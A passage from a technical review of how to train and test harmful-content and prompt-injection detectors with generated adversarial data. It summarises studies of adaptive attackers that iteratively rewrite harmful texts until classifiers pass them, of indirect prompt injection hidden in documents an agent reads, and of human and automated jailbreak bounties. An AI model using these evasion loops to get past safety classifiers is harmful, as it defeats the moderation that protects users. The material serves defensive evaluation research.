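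Selecting which generated texts to train on had a much larger effect. Ilin and colleagues compared the embeddings of their generated ToxicChat-style queries with those of real validation examples and kept only the queries that were sufficiently similar. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 55% with all one million queries to 77% with the selected ones. If the validation examples were separate from the test set, selecting training texts this way is an easy and effective use of in-domain data. However, the method would also discard unusual attacks, which may be the reason a team generated adversarial data.

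### Pooling, order and forgetting

A team can mix generated and in-domain data in every training batch, or train on one and then the other. Training in sequence is faster when a detector already exists, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, where the network loses what it learned before. This happens because the network uses the same weights for all its abilities. When it trains only on new texts, each update reduces the error on those texts without accounting for damage to the earlier abilities.

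The order of training therefore determines which source influences the detector more. Cardiff-RoBERTa's performance on Davidson and the F1 on ToxicChat in Ilin and colleagues' experiment both fell after training that ended with generated texts. Training on generated data first and in-domain data last should make forgetting help the team, because the final updates teach the detector the local labelling policy. Shubeli and colleagues' detectors improved greatly when in-domain data came last, although their first dataset was not generated.

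Including some old data when training on new data, known as rehearsal, prevents most forgetting. Lee and colleagues updated their detector to recognise requests encoded as numbers. They used only 25 new examples and sampled from both the old and the new data at every training step. AUPR on the encoded requests rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, and AUPR on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8. Since the 25 examples were apparently all harmful, the detector may have learned that encoded text is always dangerous. Sangfor's system avoids this by also generating harmless requests in each new disguise.

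That system uses the safest and slowest form of rehearsal. For every update, it trains a new detector from the base model on all the data it has kept. Over six updates, its average F1 on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8. Ming and colleagues compared it with AdaptiveGuard, which makes small adjustments to an existing detector when new inputs look unusual. They gave AdaptiveGuard the same generated batches for the four threats that triggered it, and it scored 2.7 to 11.9 points lower on those threats than the final Sangfor model. AdaptiveGuard still averaged 85.9 on the general benchmarks, so it had forgotten little, but its updates seem to have been too small for it to learn the new threats fully.

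Easy examples matter within the new data too. When Ming and colleagues trained a new detector only on texts that the old one got wrong or was unsure about, F1 was 90.1 on gambling and 89.4 on role-play. Adding some easy texts raised these scores to 98.6 and 98.4. The old detector missed most gambling content, so its errors were mainly harmful texts. Without the easy texts, the new detector flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling queries, compared with 1.5% when they were included. Adversarial selection has this effect whenever a detector errs mostly in one direction, and a team that collects only successful attacks always selects errors in one direction.

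Pooling also gives the smaller source little weight when the sources differ greatly in size. If a team shuffles 1,000 in-domain posts into 100,000 generated ones, only about one example in a hundred comes from the platform. The team can correct this by fixing the share of each batch that comes from its own posts, which corresponds to choosing α in the error bound. It should choose the share by testing different values on labelled in-domain posts held out of training. The averaging example suggests trying larger shares as the number of in-domain posts grows.

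### Four training sets for measuring complementarity

Two data sources are complementary if each improves a detector in ways that more of the other would not. Testing this requires four training sets, shown here for a team with 2,000 labelled posts.

| Training set | In-domain | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain only | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Generated only | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
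| Both, at equal total size | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Comparing the full combination with the in-domain set shows whether adding generated texts to the team's posts improves the detector. But a gain could come simply from doubling the amount of data. The equal-sized mixture rules out this explanation because each generated text replaces a real post.

If the equal-sized mixture performs better than both single-source sets, the sources are complementary, meaning that the generated texts cover something the real posts lack, such as rare kinds of abuse. This could not happen in the averaging example, where each generated item is just a worse version of an in-domain one. If the mixture performs worse than the in-domain set but the full combination performs better, generated texts are useful but less so than real posts, and the team should add them only while labelling is too expensive.

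Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Pecher and colleagues compared training on each source alone, Lee and colleagues compared a labelled dataset with the full combination, and Kang and colleagues' table has no combined set. Casula and Tonelli came closest to controlling for size, by repeating real posts, but they did not train a detector on generated texts alone.

Three details could spoil the comparison:

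- **Training length.** All four detectors should get the same number of weight updates, with enough training for the smallest set.
- **Hidden real data.** Posts that the team used to train or prompt the generator also count as in-domain data. The in-domain detector should train on them too, unlike in Kang and colleagues' comparison.
- **Balance.** Every set needs the same proportion of harmful texts, and both classes should come from both sources to prevent a source shortcut.

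The team should train each detector several times. It should also test each one separately on new in-domain posts and on other datasets, because Lee and colleagues' results could have led to opposite conclusions depending on the test set. Repeating the experiment with 100, 500 and 2,000 real posts would also show how the value of generated data changes as the team labels more posts. For example, if a detector trained on 500 real posts plus generated data performs as well as one trained on 800 real posts alone, the generated data has saved the team from labelling 300 posts.

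## Testing whether robustness improved

Developers often call a detector more robust after training it on adversarial samples. They may mean that it works on other datasets, that it recognises harmful text from unfamiliar language models, or that it holds up when someone keeps rewriting a text until it passes. A detector can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another, so each claim needs its own test.

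| Claim | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to other datasets | Train without any text from one dataset, then test on it | Recall and false-positive rate on that dataset |
| Resistance to new generators | Train without any sample from one generator, then test on its output | Recall on the samples that a judge confirms as harmful |
| Resistance to an adaptive attacker | Rewrite texts repeatedly in response to the finished detector's decisions | Share of texts that pass and are still harmful after a fixed number of attempts |

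Setting aside a random tenth of the generated samples tests none of these claims, because the same generator wrote the other nine tenths.

### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious chatbot prompts on about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, which became 17 after he merged two. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. If developers split the pooled data at random, a detector can classify every prompt from those eleven datasets by recognising its source, which is called a source shortcut. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage by training the detector on 16 datasets, testing it on the seventeenth, and repeating this for every dataset. According to the summary of Fomin's results in *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), ordinary splits inflated AUC by up to 8.4 points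 compared with this test.

Developers must hold closely related datasets out of training together. Fomin merged his two related datasets because both came from games that gave the chatbot identical instructions. With generated data, developers must also keep the test dataset out of the generator's training, its prompts and any choice of labelling threshold. This rules out all five of CITA's benchmarks as test datasets, and HateXplain for *PersonaHate*.

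A dataset with only one class has no AUC, but developers can still measure recall or the false-positive rate on it, using a threshold they chose beforehand. Choosing the best threshold separately for each test dataset would hide calibration errors.

### Memorised benchmarks

Public benchmarks are on the web, so a model's pretraining data may include the test texts even when fine-tuning excludes them.

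In an extreme case, Neves and colleagues found that protectai-v2, a detector with 184 million parameters, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for their project. Its F1 was 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers conclude that the detector had memorised public attacks like those in the first set.

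Other explanations are at least as likely. Neves and colleagues describe the JBB-Behaviors scores as the best over all thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667, so the F1 of zero must come from a fixed threshold. At that threshold the detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC of 0.600 shows that its scores still separated the classes slightly. The tasks also differ, since protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, while JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests for harmful things. With only 50 prompts, a detector that misclassifies 5% of such prompts would still get a perfect score about 8% of the time.

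GuardNet, a detector that Neves and colleagues built from three small networks, is a clearer example of a misleading score. On the same 50 prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. On the 200 prompts in JBB-Behaviors, its highest F1 was 0.714, at a threshold of 0.80 chosen using those same prompts. That is less than five points better than flagging every prompt, and at that threshold it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

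*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every model in the published comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. But more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. This difference alone would lower the accuracy of any model that is better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones. The recall columns below are new calculations that remove this effect. They are ranges because Young does not report results for the ten harmless prompts separately.

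| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest models missed far more of the new harmful prompts, but Llama Guard 3 did not. Its accuracy fell by 26 points only because the new set contains so few harmless prompts, which it nearly always passes. Young suggests that the older Granite model may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least. But that smaller drop is no advantage, because the model catches about as many of the new attacks as the newer Granite model does and wrongly flags 34% of harmless prompts overall,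 compared with 12% for the newer model.

Even for the strongest models, memorisation is only one possible cause, and Young says the results do not prove it. He wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and some of the labels are debatable. One of his examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want a chatbot to answer. A better test for memorisation would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. If recall still fell sharply, familiarity with the public prompts would be the most likely reason.

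*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin et al., 2026) tested four existing detectors on newly generated comments for real Reddit threads. The detectors' average accuracy was between 63% and 94% on six older benchmarks of hate speech and abuse, but 13.5% on the main set of new comments. These comments imitate trolling, and the detectors averaged only 24% and 29% on two older trolling benchmarks, so most of the difference comes from the type of harm. A second set kept the type of harm roughly constant by imitating the categories of an older abuse benchmark, and accuracy still fell from 63% on the benchmark to 31% on the new comments. In a check of 100 harmful and harmless comments, the majority of five annotators agreed with the intended label 96% of the time, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the fall.

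### Leaving out whole generators

A detector that learns patterns specific to one language model's text can do well on that model's samples and badly on another's. Hartvigsen and colleagues found a similar difference between samples from two ways of prompting the same model. The direct test is to exclude a generator completely from the training data and then test the detector on its samples. Preferably, the training data would also exclude other models from the same company, which may produce text in a similar style.

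In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) ran this test on a detector of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or customer record that an AI agent will read. They trained the detector, a small version of DeBERTa-v3 with 142 million parameters, on 660 attacks written by two Claude models and on 3,070 harmless texts. The table gives its recall on attacks not in the training data.

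| Test attacks | Number | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same generators, four unseen applications | 133 | 99.2% | 97.7–100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% | 81.4–89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% | 83.3–95.6% |

The detector missed 1 of 133 attacks from the familiar generators. With two new generators, it missed about one in seven attacks from GPT-5.4-mini and one in ten from Gemini. Most of what it learned therefore carries over to new generators, but testing only on the familiar ones would have greatly understated its miss rate. Excluding a type of attack from training had a similar effect. When Dingeto and Leeney trained the detector on two of the three main types, it caught 82% to 89% of the third.

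Unfamiliar style may not have caused the extra misses, because GPT-5.4-mini may simply write subtler attacks. Dingeto and Leeney could find out by training another detector on attacks from all four generators. If it still missed one in seven of GPT-5.4-mini's attacks, those attacks would be harder for any detector of this kind. Leaving out each generator in turn would also show whether some provide better training data than others.

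For toxic text, Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test. Training detectors on GPT-3.5 replies greatly raised recall on replies from a different generator, the trained LLaMA, which suggests that generated data can help against a new generator.

A detector that resists new generators may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Dingeto and Leeney also placed their detector in front of three AI agents and replayed attacks that had worked without it. The attack success rate fell from 86–88% to about 11%. But the attacker had written those texts without facing the detector and could not revise them. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier partly because the attacks share surface patterns, and an attacker who noticed which texts got through could stop using those patterns.

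### Attackers who keep rewriting

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, measured what happens when the attacker does get that chance. They started with 5,002 real texts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The texts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users to other sites. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups of similar texts. For each group, the test repeats a loop up to twelve times:

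1. A language model rewrites every text in the group according to a shared strategy.
2. The detector under test labels the new versions.
3. A judge compares each new version with the original and rates from 0 to 1 how recognisable the harmful intent still is.
4. Another model studies the results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

A strategy's score is the average of b · c over the group, where b is 1 if the detector passes the text and 0 otherwise, and c is the judge's rating. Making a text harmless therefore adds nothing to the score. For the final results, an attack counts as successful if the detector passes the text and the judge rates it at least 0.5.

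Seven large language models used as detectors missed an average of 38.4% of the original texts. After twelve rounds, the attack success rate was 80.3%. It was about 73% for each of the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

Jian and colleagues then tested whether ordinary moderation data would improve robustness. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. Experts had labelled the posts in the same five categories. The table gives attack success rates after twelve rounds.

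| Model | All texts, before | All texts, after | Abuse only, before | Abuse only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 97.0% |

Fine-tuning barely changed the results. Even the small improvement in Qwen3-4B came mostly from pornographic content, where the rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

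This is evidence that a fixed set of real posts gives little protection against an adaptive attacker. It does not show that generated adversarial data would do better, because Jian and colleagues trained no model on rewritten texts. Such a model might be just as easy to defeat once the attacker had twelve new attempts. They also report results on the original texts only for the seven large models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning improved the smaller ones even on ordinary posts. With success rates near 90%, twelve rounds may be too many to distinguish one weak detector from another. The number of rounds an attacker needs to get a text through would be a more sensitive measure.

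Replaying old attacks is a poor substitute for running the attack loop again. Jian and colleagues took texts that had evolved against one of the three best models and tested them on the other two. The texts succeeded 49% to 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for the original texts and 73% for texts evolved against the model itself, so replaying reproduced a little less than half of the increase. A team that trains on successful attacks and then replays similar ones will likewise overestimate its progress, because those attacks weren't developed against the new detector. It needs to run new attacks against both the old and new detectors, with the same number of attempts for each.

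The result also depends strongly on the attacker. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the texts, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or wrote something harmless. Gemini already missed 37.1% of the original texts, so twelve rounds of rewriting raised the rate by only 2.8 points with Qwen and lowered it with GPT-5.5. An evaluation that used only GPT-5.5 would have made Gemini look extremely robust. Reporting the miss rate both before and after rewriting guards against this mistake.

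Checking whether the rewritten texts are still harmful matters as much. People reviewed 438 that had passed the detectors. They considered 228 (84%) of the 272 that the judge had rated as still harmful to be harmful, along with 128 (77%) of the 166 it had rated as no longer harmful. Because of those 128, Jian and colleagues call their success rates conservative lower bounds.

That is doubtful for the smaller models. If 16% of their successes are false, a rate of 91.2% (the average for the six versions) includes about 15 points of harmless text. If 77% of the remaining 8.8% are overlooked successes, they add back less than 7 points, so the true rate would be at most about 83%. This assumes that the judge was equally accurate for every model. Correcting the rates would probably not change the comparison before and after fine-tuning much, but it could matter where two detectors differ by only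 a few points.

### Human and automated red teams

An automated attacker can only try attacks that its language models can generate, so Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, their detectors for weapons-related content. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The reward was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a forbidden subject. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

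This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. The later version, which did well in automated tests, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But the red teamers never attacked that version, so the results do not establish that one detector both resisted human attackers and rarely refused ordinary traffic.

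Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later tested robustness and refusal rate together. They set a system of the older design to refuse about 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations and asked people to try to make it answer eight questions. In 695,000 queries, participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities, each of which let them get answers to more than five of the questions. With four of these, they got answers to all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype's record evidently did not carry over to a version with a practical refusal rate.

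Their final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours, no participant got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The four successful attacks on the older system only had to get half that detail, so the two results are not directly comparable. Bounty participants also failed by the stricter definition against an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers with similar skill, time and equipment.

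Automated tools have since become better at this work than most people. Anthropic compared an automated system with the human bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system did better in 23 of 24 tests and finished within 48 hours, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports. In one of the human bounties, participants spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hours of human effort are therefore no longer enough to show that a detector is hard to break.

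These tests show that training on generated data can produce detectors that resist determined attackers in a narrow domain. They don't establish that generated data is better than real data for this, because nobody attacked an equivalent detector trained on real conversations.

### False alarms on real traffic

A detector can do better on all three robustness tests by flagging more texts, harmful or not, and EvoHarmBench does not measure false positives. On real traffic, where harmful texts are rare, even a small rise in false positives has a large effect.

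Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, 1% of them harmful, and a detector catches 92% of the harmful ones. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the share of harmful posts, its precision is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| False-positive rate | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 920 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 920 | 990 | 48% |
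| 0.1% | 920 | 99 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, moderators would review more than five harmless posts for every harmful one. Training on adversarial samples might raise recall from 92% to 97%, but would raise precision only from 15.7% to 16.4%. If the same training raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, precision would fall from 48% to 33%, even with the higher recall. Whether catching 50 more harmful posts justifies nearly 1,000 more false alarms depends on the harm and on what happens to a flagged post.

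To compare detectors fairly, a team can set each one's threshold to produce the same false-positive rate on a random sample of the platform's harmless posts, then keep that threshold for all three robustness tests. The sample should include the kinds of hard negatives that occur on the platform. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report their results this way in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. Their method, in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, 44% of the flags would be correct if one conversation in a hundred were harmful, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

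Measuring such low rates takes many harmless texts. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless texts. Each of Kang and colleagues' Chinese test sets has 500, which could at best show that the rate is below 0.6%. Dingeto and Leeney's detector flagged none of 110 real harmless texts, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, if 1% of the texts an agent reads contained an attack, nearly three out of four alarms could be false.
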